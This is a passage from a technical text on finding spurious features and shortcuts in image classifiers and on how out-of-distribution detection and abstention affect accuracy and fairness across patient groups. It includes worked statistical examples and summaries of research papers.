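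Combining hospitals can also make a gap harder to interpret. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant race difference in AUC within either hospital for any of the 117 classifiers, but when they pooled all their patients, the difference was significant for 40. They point out that the hospitals had different proportions of each race, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. But the pooled data also included more patients, which makes small differences easier to detect. The median difference was 5.9 points in the pooled data and 6.0 points at the first hospital alone, so the larger sample may explain at least some of the change in significance. The researchers recommend reporting each hospital separately, which avoids confusing hospital differences with race differences but requires enough patients from every group at every hospital.

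## Methods for finding the features a classifier relies on

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far because they already suspected a particular feature, such as a hospital's metal token, a grassy background or a JPEG setting. If investigators can name a feature, they can change it and see whether the classifier's answers change. Otherwise, they need a method that proposes candidates, and each method misses some kinds of feature. Statistics like Cramér's V can show that a feature is associated with a label in the training data, but not that a particular network uses it.

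### Changing a suspected feature

In an intervention test, the investigator changes one feature in a set of images, leaves the rest of each image alone, and counts how often the classifier's answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this kind of test to confirm that networks had learned a shortcut they had planted in the training images. They marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. After training, they added the same mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network switched to the marked class for more than 85% of these images, the researchers counted it as relying on the mark.

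Suppose an auditor suspects that compression affects a skin classifier's answers more for one group of patients than another. The auditor takes 500 photographs from each group, saves every one again as a JPEG of quality 75 and compares the labels before and after. The label changes on 30 photographs in group A and 75 in group B, or 6% and 15%. The 95% margin of error for this 9-point gap is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 500) = 0.038

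or 3.8 points, so the true gap is probably between 5 and 13 points.

Re-encoding caused the changed labels, assuming the classifier always gives the same answer for the same file. It is less clear why more labels changed in group B. Group B may have more photographs with scores close to the threshold. If 80 photographs in group A and 200 in group B were that close, and re-encoding changed the label on 37.5% of them in both groups, 30 labels would change in group A and 75 in group B. The auditor could check this by comparing photographs from the two groups that had similar scores before re-encoding. Group B's photographs might also come from different cameras, or lose more useful detail when compressed.

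The test also doesn't show that the classifier treats compression as evidence for a diagnosis. If the classifier did, most of the changes should be in the same direction, for example from "cancer" to "harmless". Roughly equal numbers of changes in both directions would suggest that lost detail is the cause. A changed label can also correct a mistake. If there are two possible labels, and 40 of group B's 75 changes made a right answer wrong while 35 made a wrong answer right, the group's error rate would rise by only one percentage point.

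Many features are harder to change in isolation than a JPEG setting. Blacking out a background produces a kind of image absent from the network's training data, so any drop in accuracy could come from the black patch itself. Singla and Feizi therefore added noise to parts of the image in *Salient ImageNet*. Hiding an object is also difficult, as *Spurious Features Everywhere* points out, because a mask that follows the object's edge still reveals its shape, and a rectangle around it can cover much of the picture.

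Unlike shortcut testing, intervention tests need only the classifier's answers, so outside auditors can use them.

### Classifying the background alone

An investigator can also keep the suspected feature and remove everything else. In a background-only test, the investigator trains a new network on patches that contain no part of the object, as in the experiment with the blank corners of face portraits. Erukude and colleagues describe a similar result for Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, where a network classified small background patches correctly 30.75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

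High accuracy reveals a potential shortcut in the collection, but a network trained on the full images may not take it.

Many medical images have no irrelevant corner to cut out. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose training a network on altered versions of the whole images. They used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and a wavelet transform, which separates coarse detail from fine. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the wavelet transform lowered accuracy from 59% to 50%. On collections photographed under controlled conditions, which earlier tests had shown to contain imaging artefacts, accuracy usually stayed about the same or rose. They therefore treat the absence of a drop as a warning sign that a network may be relying on artefacts.

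The evidence for this rule is thin. Accuracy on the Yale Faces collection rose from 70% to 80%, but the test set was 15% of only 165 images, so the rise amounts to two or three pictures. Accuracy on another collection stayed at 100%, perhaps only because its objects are easy to recognise. Erukude and colleagues caution that passing the test does not rule out other biases.

### Inspecting a network's internal features

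When investigators don't suspect a particular feature, they can use the network's own features as candidates. For each one, they can look at the images that activate it most strongly and judge what those images have in common. This works better with adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered to fool them, because their features more often correspond to something a person can recognise.

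The procedure in *Salient ImageNet* works as follows:

1. Run the training images through an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and record the 2,048 features in the layer before the logits.
2. For each class, multiply each feature's average value by its weight in the class's logit, and keep the five features with the largest results.
3. For each of these features, show five people the images that activate it most, heat maps of where it responds, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it.
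4. Count the feature as spurious if most of them think it responds to the background or a separate object.

Singla and Feizi applied this method to 232 ImageNet classes and got five features for each, or 1,160 in total. People judged 160 of them to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

The researchers then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise only to the parts of an image where a feature responded. Without noise, the network correctly classified 95.4% of a set of drake (male duck) images. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This is good evidence that the network relied on the water, although each test used only 65 images.

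Examining five features per class is probably not enough, because spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues such as race or gender, which a heat map cannot locate.

#### Combinations of features

A single feature often serves several classes, since 2,048 features have to cover 1,000 of them. The top five features for a class may also respond to nearly the same images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues therefore examined combinations of features. For every training image of a class, they multiplied each feature by its weight for that class and subtracted the class average. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, each at right angles to the others. This lets them write the logit of class k as

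f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α_D(x) + a constant

where α₁(x) is the contribution of the first component to the logit of image x, and so on. One component for "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the class's training images.

The researchers looked for components that can trigger the label without the object by starting from a plain grey image and altering it to increase one component's contribution. For each class, they selected the ten components whose altered images got the highest confidence. A person then inspected these, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

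Neuhaus and colleagues then searched nine million photographs for images that contain a spurious feature but not the object, such as graffiti without a freight car. Their test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such images for each of 100 pairs of class and feature. A network that does not rely on graffiti should give photographs of freight cars a higher "freight car" probability than images of graffiti alone. The average AUC, which measures how often the object's images score higher, was 80% to 88% for three ordinary networks trained only on standard ImageNet. It was 89% to 92% for four networks that had first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has separate classes for some of the spurious objects.

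The test set is deliberately difficult because the researchers kept only images that at least two of four networks had already misclassified. These figures are therefore not error rates for typical photographs of graffiti.

They also intervened inside the network by removing the spurious components' positive contributions from the logits. This raised the adversarially trained network's average AUC from 63.0% to 76.3% and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. The other networks improved less, by at most 2.5 points among the examples above.

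#### Ranking images by their spurious features

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the *Salient ImageNet* procedure to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues found fewer, partly because they counted only features that could trigger the label by themselves.

Moayeri and colleagues used the features to sort existing images. An image's spuriosity is the average, over all the spurious features of its class, of

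(the feature's value − its class average) / its standard deviation in the class

Suppose the class "otter" has two spurious features. A photograph that is 2 standard deviations above average on one and 1 above on the other has a spuriosity of 1.5. Photographs of otters in water rank higher than photographs of otters on land.

The researchers compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class. All 89 networks they tested were less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, by about 10% to 30%. Classes with a large gap in one network tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69. This suggests the networks learned the same shortcuts from the data they share.

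However, ranking compares different images instead of changing one feature of the same image. An otter on land may also be further from the camera or partly hidden, and the gap would include the effects of those differences.

A spurious feature can also lower accuracy when it is present. In 15.7% of the classes, networks did worse on the highest-ranked images. For "car wheel", their accuracy was 54.2% lower on these images. The images often show so much of the car that a network might reasonably label them as a type of car. A gap near zero could therefore result from two opposite effects cancelling out.

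Comparing the top and bottom of a ranking can reveal cues that a heat map alone would not. In the CelebA portraits, one feature that a classifier used to identify hair colour responded to faces. The people in the highest-ranked images all appeared to be of one race, and those in the lowest-ranked images of another. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a network may associate brown skin with brown hair and make mistakes on blond people with brown skin. The images make this inference plausible, but confirming it would require counting such mistakes.

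### Generating images that get a chosen result

A collection of photographs may contain no example of a particular mistake. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, addressed this by generating new images on which a classifier has a chosen confidence. The investigator supplies a classifier, an image generator and a target. The algorithm then draws images with a probability proportional to

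p(x) × e^(−(c(x) − c*)² / (2σ²))

where p(x) is how likely the generator is to produce image x, c(x) is the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, c* is the target and σ is 0.05. If the target is 1, an image with a confidence of 0.95 keeps 61% of its original weight, while an image with a confidence of 0.80 keeps only 0.03%.

To find confident mistakes, the researchers left one class out of the generator, so any image assigned to that class was misclassified. They tested a classifier on CLEVR scenes, which are computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. One scene had only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier classified it as containing one sphere with 97.1% confidence. A heat map highlighted a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%, which confirmed that the cylinder had caused the mistake.

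The sampler also found scenes that the classifier confidently but wrongly labelled as having two cylinders, a mistake it did not make on any of the 15,000 test images. Test sets can also overstate a classifier's errors. Of 84 apparent high-confidence mistakes on MNIST test digits, 60 were digits with the wrong label in the test set.

The method works only with generators that have few inputs, which limits it to fairly simple images. Booth and colleagues also warn that users may trust a classifier too much if the search finds nothing wrong.

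#### Counterfactual photographs

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a diffusion model to search for more realistic images. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a text description. The method leaves the diffusion model unchanged and adjusts the starting noise and the guidance until the finished image meets a goal.

In one experiment, researchers tried to produce images that CLIP assigned to a class with high confidence but a standard ImageNet classifier did not. The resulting images showed that CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", probably because it matches images to the words in a class name. They then found real photographs that produced the same errors. CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts as "steel arch bridge".

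The algorithm can also produce a counterfactual, a photograph altered as little as possible to get a different label. To do this, it raises the new label's probability and penalises changes outside the object. The researchers altered photographs of viaducts that CLIP had misclassified until it labelled them correctly. The changes suggested that CLIP was distinguishing the two kinds of bridge by the shape of the arch.

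One test for spurious features is to change an image's background while protecting the object from change. For "fiddler crab", strengthening a suspected feature made the sandy background more prominent, and weakening it removed the sand. The network's confidence changed greatly, although the crab stayed almost the same.

In a user study, people preferred these counterfactuals to those of an earlier method in 59.5% of comparisons and preferred the earlier ones in 18.1%. These ratings are evidence that the pictures look convincing, but not that people can identify the cause of a mistake from them. A diffusion model might change both the colour of the stone and the shape of the arch, and an investigator would have to test each change separately.

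#### Why realistic images hide some faults

People can interpret the results of these searches because the search stays close to natural images. An unrestricted search would tend to return an adversarial example that looks unchanged or a picture of meaningless patterns, and a person would learn little from either. *BAYES-TREX* avoids such images because p(x) is close to zero for them, and *DiG-IN* can produce only what its diffusion model can generate.

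A search restricted to the data manifold also misses faults outside it. A classifier might be 99% confident that static is a "4", but a sampler that gives static a near-zero probability will never return it. Sampling from the whole pixel space, however, returns almost no images that a user would submit.

Generated images are probably also poorly suited to finding metadata traces. A diffusion model produces every picture with the same decoder, so its pictures don't vary in camera and compression history as real files do. Re-encoding real photographs is a more direct test.

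### Grouping a classifier's errors

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, its mistakes may have something in common. Slice discovery is the search for groups of similar images, called slices, on which a classifier does badly. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs only the network and a labelled test set. The method starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the clusters whose features inside the network are most similar. From the stage at which the clusters are most distinct, it selects those on which the network's accuracy is less than two thirds of its overall accuracy. The investigator then views each selected cluster, with heat maps, next to a similar cluster on which the network does well.

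To test the method, the researchers trained a smile classifier on data in which black hair and smiling usually occurred together. The classifier was 93% accurate on test images, but the heat maps for the worst clusters were centred on the hair. The method also found images of screens that a network for recognising everyday objects had labelled "cup", and images of teddy bears it had labelled "bed".

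Some of the clusters are likely to arise by chance. The smallest clusters have five images, and a network that is right 93% of the time will get at least two images wrong in about 4% of random groups of that size. Among 300 such groups, about 13 would look like failures even if the mistakes had no common cause. An investigator should check a suspicious cluster on new images. Krishnakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only shortcuts that lower test accuracy, so it would miss one that works on the whole test set.

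Another problem is that a cluster may be hard to describe. *VISCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool that also shows which internal features are active in a weak cluster but not in a similar, stronger one. One cluster with 40% accuracy seemed to have no theme until the tool showed features that respond to text and background textures. The images were of smiling athletes in stadiums. The users in the paper's examples are hypothetical, so the examples do not measure how well real users would do.

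Later methods describe the slices in words. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, describes a method that groups images by their content and the classifier's errors, then matches each group to the closest phrase in a prepared list. Such a method can only produce descriptions that are already on its list.

Language models could remove this limit by proposing explanations of their own. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests conditions under which a vision system might fail, a vision-language model finds images that meet them, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common in those images. *GH-ESD* reports that the resulting groups of images are understandable and help improve the systems. However, the tests used systems that locate and outline objects, so it is unclear how well the method would find shortcuts in image classifiers.

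People may also be able to label fewer errors by hand. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose which errors a person should examine. For several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels that say which slice an error belongs to. The experiment used toxic comments, and people had already defined the slices, so finding an unknown visual cue could be considerably harder.

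### Heat maps and features nobody suspected

Many of these methods use heat maps, which are much less reliable on their own. Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on networks with the planted shortcuts described above. In one task, the network estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and every training image of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. The researchers scored how similar four types of heat map were to an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and one above 0.75 is high.

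The scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, so the heat maps highlighted it, but the scores were still 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored it. A person who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a network that ignored it was using it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on a blurred background.

The researchers also examined heat maps for X-rays without the tag, since an investigator who doesn't suspect a tag might look only at these. They conclude that such maps do not reveal the problem. For three of the four types, the maps from the two kinds of network were not very similar, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But an investigator with only one network would have nothing to compare its maps with, so this difference would be of little use.

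The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw heat maps, some saw how much the classifier relied on named concepts, and some saw the training images that had most influenced its answers. The researchers warned only half of the groups about possible spurious features. These are the median ratings:

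| Explanation | No warning, ordinary classifier | No warning, classifier with shortcut | Warning, ordinary classifier | Warning, classifier with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the classifier with the shortcut. With heat maps, its median rating was one point lower than the ordinary classifier's, so the heat maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough to stop people from using it.

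*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective even when the spurious feature is unknown. Heat maps have also been useful in practice. Erukude and colleagues describe a study of networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The heat maps often highlighted text or areas outside the lungs, and sometimes areas outside the body. Heat maps also pointed to the hair in *UDIS* and to the red cylinder in *BAYES-TREX*.

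The disagreement is smaller than it seems. In the successful cases, the cue was visible and in one place, and the investigators either knew where a relevant cue should be or had already selected images that the classifier got wrong. Adebayo and colleagues themselves found that heat maps can confirm a visible cue if the investigator already suspects it and examines images containing it. Heat maps can also highlight a cue that the network ignores, so the investigator should still remove the cue and check whether the answer changes, as Booth and colleagues did with the cylinder. A compression trace is invisible and spread across the whole image, so a heat map is unlikely to reveal it.

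## Rejecting unfamiliar images, and whose images are rejected

Investigators can miss a shortcut, and users may submit images that nobody thought to test. Abstention offers some protection without a list of known faults. The classifier gives each image x a score S(x) and follows a simple rule:

answer if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise pass the image to a person or another test

Raising the threshold λ makes the classifier reject more images. Developers use the threshold in OOD detection to reject foreign images, which come from a different source than the training data. They also use it in selective classification to reject ordinary images that the classifier would get wrong.

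### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, S(x) = max p_k. The energy score also reflects the size of the logits, which softmax discards. It is the logarithm of the sum on the bottom of the softmax fraction:

S(x) = ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of −6, −9 and −10, 93.6%, but their energy scores are 4.07 and −5.93 respectively.

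A third family of scores measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, studied the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies. If h is the image's list of features, μ_k is the average list for class k, and the matrix Σ records how features vary within classes, the score is

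S(x) = −min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

If the features vary independently, this formula divides each feature's difference from the class average by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A difference of 3 adds 1 to the distance if the standard deviation is 3, but 36 if it is 0.5. The minus sign gives the highest scores to the closest images. A simpler version uses the distance to the nearest training images.

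### Two measures of a detector

Researchers usually report two measures of OOD detection, the AUROC and the FPR95. The AUROC is the AUC used in earlier sections, here the probability that a random ordinary image scores higher than a random foreign one. The FPR95 is the share of foreign images that the detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of ordinary images. A "false positive" here is an accepted foreign image, not a healthy person labelled ill.

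Suppose a hospital sends a lung classifier 100,000 X-rays, of which 100 show other body parts, and uses a detector with an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 40% to reject unfamiliar images. The AUROC means that the detector scores a random chest X-ray above a random X-ray of another body part 90% of the time. At the threshold that accepts 95% of chest X-rays, the detector rejects 60 of the 100 X-rays of other body parts and accepts 40. It also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 chest X-rays, so only about 1% of the rejected images show other body parts. Neither measure depends on how rare such images are, so a detector with good results can still send reviewers mostly false alarms.

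### Detection in 2026

Detectors still accept many unfamiliar images. Janiak and colleagues tested 12 vision transformers, using ImageNet as the familiar collection and five others as unfamiliar ones. They measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It averaged 52.7% for confidence, 40.1% for nearest neighbours and 37.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, which ranged from 25.3% to 45.7% across networks. Rescaling each image's features, by an amount chosen without any unfamiliar images, lowered the Mahalanobis average to 35.3%.

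Detection also depends on how engineers train the network. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. MixUp, for example, blends pairs of training photographs, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with other techniques. These are the results for two detectors on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs:

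| Training recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | FPR95, highest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, cuts off unusually large feature values before computing its score. This works well on the original network, but the newer training recipes compress the features, which largely removes the difference between ordinary and unfamiliar images that ReAct relies on. Detectors based on distances or on relations between features were more stable.

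A more accurate classifier therefore does not necessarily make unfamiliar images easier to detect. Averaged over all the detectors, detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about the level of the original recipe, then declined slightly. The type of foreign image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and recipe explained 21%, compared with 7% for the detector alone. So the ranking of detectors on one network is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

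Foreign classes that closely resemble the training classes were the hardest to detect. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, tried to improve detection by using the network's earlier layers. They trained a small network on ordinary images to predict each layer's features from the previous layer's, and treated large prediction errors as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Adding this evidence to a version of the Mahalanobis score lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 comparisons, by 4.3 points on average. It helped in all 76 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but in only 55 of 76 on ImageNet, where the most similar foreign classes remained a problem.

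Shrinking a network to fit on a cheap device can also weaken its ability to detect unfamiliar images. Kuang and Wong (2026) found this in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* when they stored the numbers in small vision transformers with only 4 bits each.

### Confident mistakes

A good detector of unfamiliar images may be useless for catching a classifier's mistakes on ordinary ones. Krumpl and colleagues tested GRAM, a detector that compares how features occur together in several of the classifier's layers. It ranked ordinary images above unfamiliar ones about 90% of the time, whether or not the classifier had labelled the ordinary images correctly. But it ranked correctly classified ordinary images above misclassified ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The classifier's confidence did so 85% of the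 time, but it ranked misclassified ordinary images above unfamiliar ones only 68% of the time. A hospital that wants to catch both misfiled X-rays and wrong diagnoses may therefore need two scores.

Mistakes with high confidence are especially dangerous because they pass the threshold and nobody reviews them. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tried to catch more of them by combining confidence with a distance. Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

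1. Collect the features of training images that the network classified correctly, and remove the 512 directions in which these features vary most. Those directions mostly separate the classes, which confidence already reflects.
2. For a new image, use the remaining directions to measure the distance to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
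3. Convert the confidence and the distance into two values between 0 and 1, s_m and s_r. A low value means that the result would be unusual for a correct answer.
4. Compute S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, choosing the weight w on ordinary validation images.

Suppose w is 0.9. An image with s_m = 0.8 and s_r = 0.01 gets a score of −0.66, while an image with 0.6 for both gets −0.51. CANARY would therefore reject the first image before the second, although the classifier is more confident about the first.

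Shin and Kim tested five networks on corrupted ImageNet photographs, drawings and other renditions, and photographs chosen because they fool networks. CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were small. For three of the networks, the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 85.4% to 85.5%, from 85.3% to 85.8% and from 83.2% to 84.1%. The Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 42% on the first of these networks, which is worse than guessing. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a mistake if the image's features are typical of the wrong class.

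### Familiar backgrounds

A shortcut can produce this kind of mistake. In the earlier cow example, classifier A relied mostly on the background. It gave an empty meadow a 73% probability of "cow" and was equally confident that a cow on a beach was not a cow. With a 70% confidence threshold, it would accept both images and misclassify them.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured the problem with Waterbirds. They trained networks on birds whose background matched the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the images, then tested them on photographs of land and water without the birds. For comparison, they used house numbers and two collections of other scenes. These are the FPR95 values for the energy score:

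| Training backgrounds that match the label | Land and water scenes | Other foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger spurious correlation makes detection much worse. The evidence is good for the other foreign images but weaker for the land and water scenes. Each figure is an average of four training runs, and for these scenes the standard deviation between runs was 12 to 13 points, almost as large as the rise in the share accepted, from 59.9% to 74.4%. The detector also accepted 60% of these scenes when the background did not predict the label, so a familiar background seems to make a foreign image hard to reject even without a spurious correlation.

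The labels the networks assigned are clearer evidence that they used the background. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

Using distances in feature space did not solve the problem. When 70% of the training backgrounds matched, replacing confidence with the Mahalanobis distance cut FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% on unrelated images, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% on the land and water scenes. A developer who tested only on unrelated images would have thought the detector was almost perfect.

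The researchers found a similar pattern with portraits. They trained networks to tell grey hair from other hair on CelebA images in which 83% of the grey-haired people were men. The energy score's FPR95 was 71.3% for bald men and 13.9% for images without faces. The networks labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. However, portraits of bald men resemble the training images in many ways besides sex. Comparing them with portraits of bald women would better test whether sex was responsible.

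### How abstention can widen a group gap

Confident mistakes may be more common in some groups than in others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five datasets with known spurious features: CelebA, Waterbirds, a set of chest X-rays and two sets of text. They grouped the examples by label and spurious feature, then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the examples that remained above it.

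Average accuracy rose on all five collections. Accuracy in the worst group fell on CelebA and showed no consistent trend on three others. On the fifth, a set of sentence pairs, accuracy in the worst group rose more slowly than in other groups. When the classifier answered only half of these pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

The X-ray classifier's task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead and miss the fluid in patients who don't have a tube. These patients most need a correct answer because they may not yet have a diagnosis.

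Jones and colleagues use the margin to explain the differences between groups. They rescale the probability p of the chosen class to ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), so that 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes about 1. The margin is this number if the answer is right and its negative if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the classifier rejects every image whose margin is between −τ and τ.

Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with mean m and a standard deviation of 1. Right answers with a confidence of τ are then e^(2mτ) times as common as wrong answers with the same confidence. If m is positive, this ratio grows with τ, so a higher threshold improves accuracy. If m is negative, the most confident answers are the least reliable. These are the results of raising the threshold from 0 to 1 for three such groups:

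| Mean margin | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on answered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% |

Abstention helps the first group most and harms the third. Jones and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for symmetric distributions. Real margins are not always symmetric, so accuracy can also fall in a group that starts above 50%, as in these invented counts:

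| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 720 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Unsure and right | 100 | 35 |
| Unsure and wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Accuracy on all images | 91.1% | 65% |
| Accuracy on confident answers | 97.3% | 60% |
| Share rejected if unsure | 17.8% | 50% |

If the classifier rejects every image it is unsure about, overall accuracy rises from 88.5% to 94.9%, but the gap between the groups widens from 26 to 37 percentage points.

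To check whether abstention favoured some groups, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but chose them without regard to group. The real classifiers were substantially less accurate on the worst-performing group than the hypothetical ones. When they trained classifiers with Group DRO, which made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention, raising the threshold improved accuracy in every group.

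### People who are rare in the training data

A distance score could also reject people because the training set contains few people like them. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have dark skin, and a detector accepts 95% of all the clinic's ordinary photographs. It could still be rejecting 24% of the photographs of patients with dark skin and 4% of those of other patients. Neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 would show this difference.

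Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose adjusting the classifier's probabilities for rare inputs instead of sorting images into familiar and foreign. They define the atypicality of an image x as

a(x) = −max_k ln P(x | class k)

They estimate these probabilities by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features, with the same spread for every class. Atypicality is then half the smallest Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant, so their method adjusts the images that a distance detector would be most likely to reject.

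The adjustment multiplies the logarithm of each class probability by a factor that depends on atypicality, then adds a separate correction for each class. Suppose a typical image and an atypical one each have two possible classes whose logits differ by 3, so confidence before adjustment is 95.3% for both. If the class corrections are equal and the factor is 1 for the typical image and 0.5 for the atypical one, confidence stays at 95.3% for the typical image and falls to 81.8% for the atypical one.

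The researchers tested the method on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of clinical photographs labelled by skin type, using a network that sorted skin conditions into nine classes. They compared their method, which didn't use anyone's skin type, with temperature scaling that used either one temperature for everyone or a separate one for each skin-tone group. Accuracy was 69% in the worst group with their method and 63% in the best group with the other two. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.2 percentage points in the worst group with their method, close to the 6.2 points in the best group with the others.

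The gain in accuracy may have little to do with atypicality. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so neither of the other methods could have improved accuracy. The class corrections can change the predicted class, so a method with only those corrections would have been a better comparison. The researchers suggest that some groups had too few photographs for separate temperatures to work better. Only 555 of the images used to fit the temperatures showed the two darkest skin types.

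The skin study measured accuracy and calibration but not how often the classifier would reject images from each group. Better calibration could increase rejections for a rare group. With a 90% confidence threshold, for example, the classifier would accept the atypical image above before the adjustment but reject it afterwards. Rejecting the image is reasonable if the answer is more likely to be wrong, but people in that group would have to wait for a review more often.

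### Wrong answers and extra reviews

Abstention can reduce the number of wrong answers a classifier gives for a group, even when it lowers accuracy on the images the classifier still answers. In the invented counts for groups A and B, abstention cuts wrong answers in group B from 35 to 20 per 100 people. Accuracy on answered images helps a doctor decide whether to trust an answer, but it leaves out everyone whose image went to a reviewer.

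Whether those people benefit depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If reviewers get 10% of the rejected images wrong, the final error rate falls from 8.9% to 4% in group A and from 35% to 25% in group B, although half of group B has to wait. If reviewers get 30% of group B's rejected images wrong, its error rate stays at 35% and the review only adds a delay. This could happen if the reviewers have also seen few such patients.

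Equalizing the rejection rates could increase errors. To reject only 18% of group B's images, the classifier would have to answer about 32 more of them. If 30% of those answers were wrong, which is the error rate across all of group B's unsure answers, this would add about 10 unreviewed mistakes.

The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. A missed melanoma is usually far worse than a few days' delay, so a skin clinic has good reason to reject more images and pay for the extra reviews. At a passport gate, repeatedly sending the same group for manual checks is a form of unequal treatment, even if every check reaches the right answer. The operator could reduce the burden by making the checks faster, but a lasting solution would require a system that recognises everyone about equally well.

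Extra reviews also don't help the 20 people in group B who get a confident wrong answer, because their images never reach a reviewer. A higher threshold might catch some of these mistakes, but if the mistakes have the highest confidence scores in the group, the classifier would have to reject nearly all of group B's other images before rejecting these.

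## What a fairness audit can establish about images it did not test

Abstention does not catch a confident mistake, so developers need to find such mistakes before anyone relies on the classifier. A fairness audit is one way to look for them, but auditors can test only some of the images that the classifier will receive. A sceptic could therefore argue as follows:

1. An audit measures group gaps on a sample of images.
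2. Classifiers with equal results on that sample can differ on other images.
3. A classifier in use receives images unlike those in the sample.
4. Passing an audit therefore does not establish that a classifier is fair in use.

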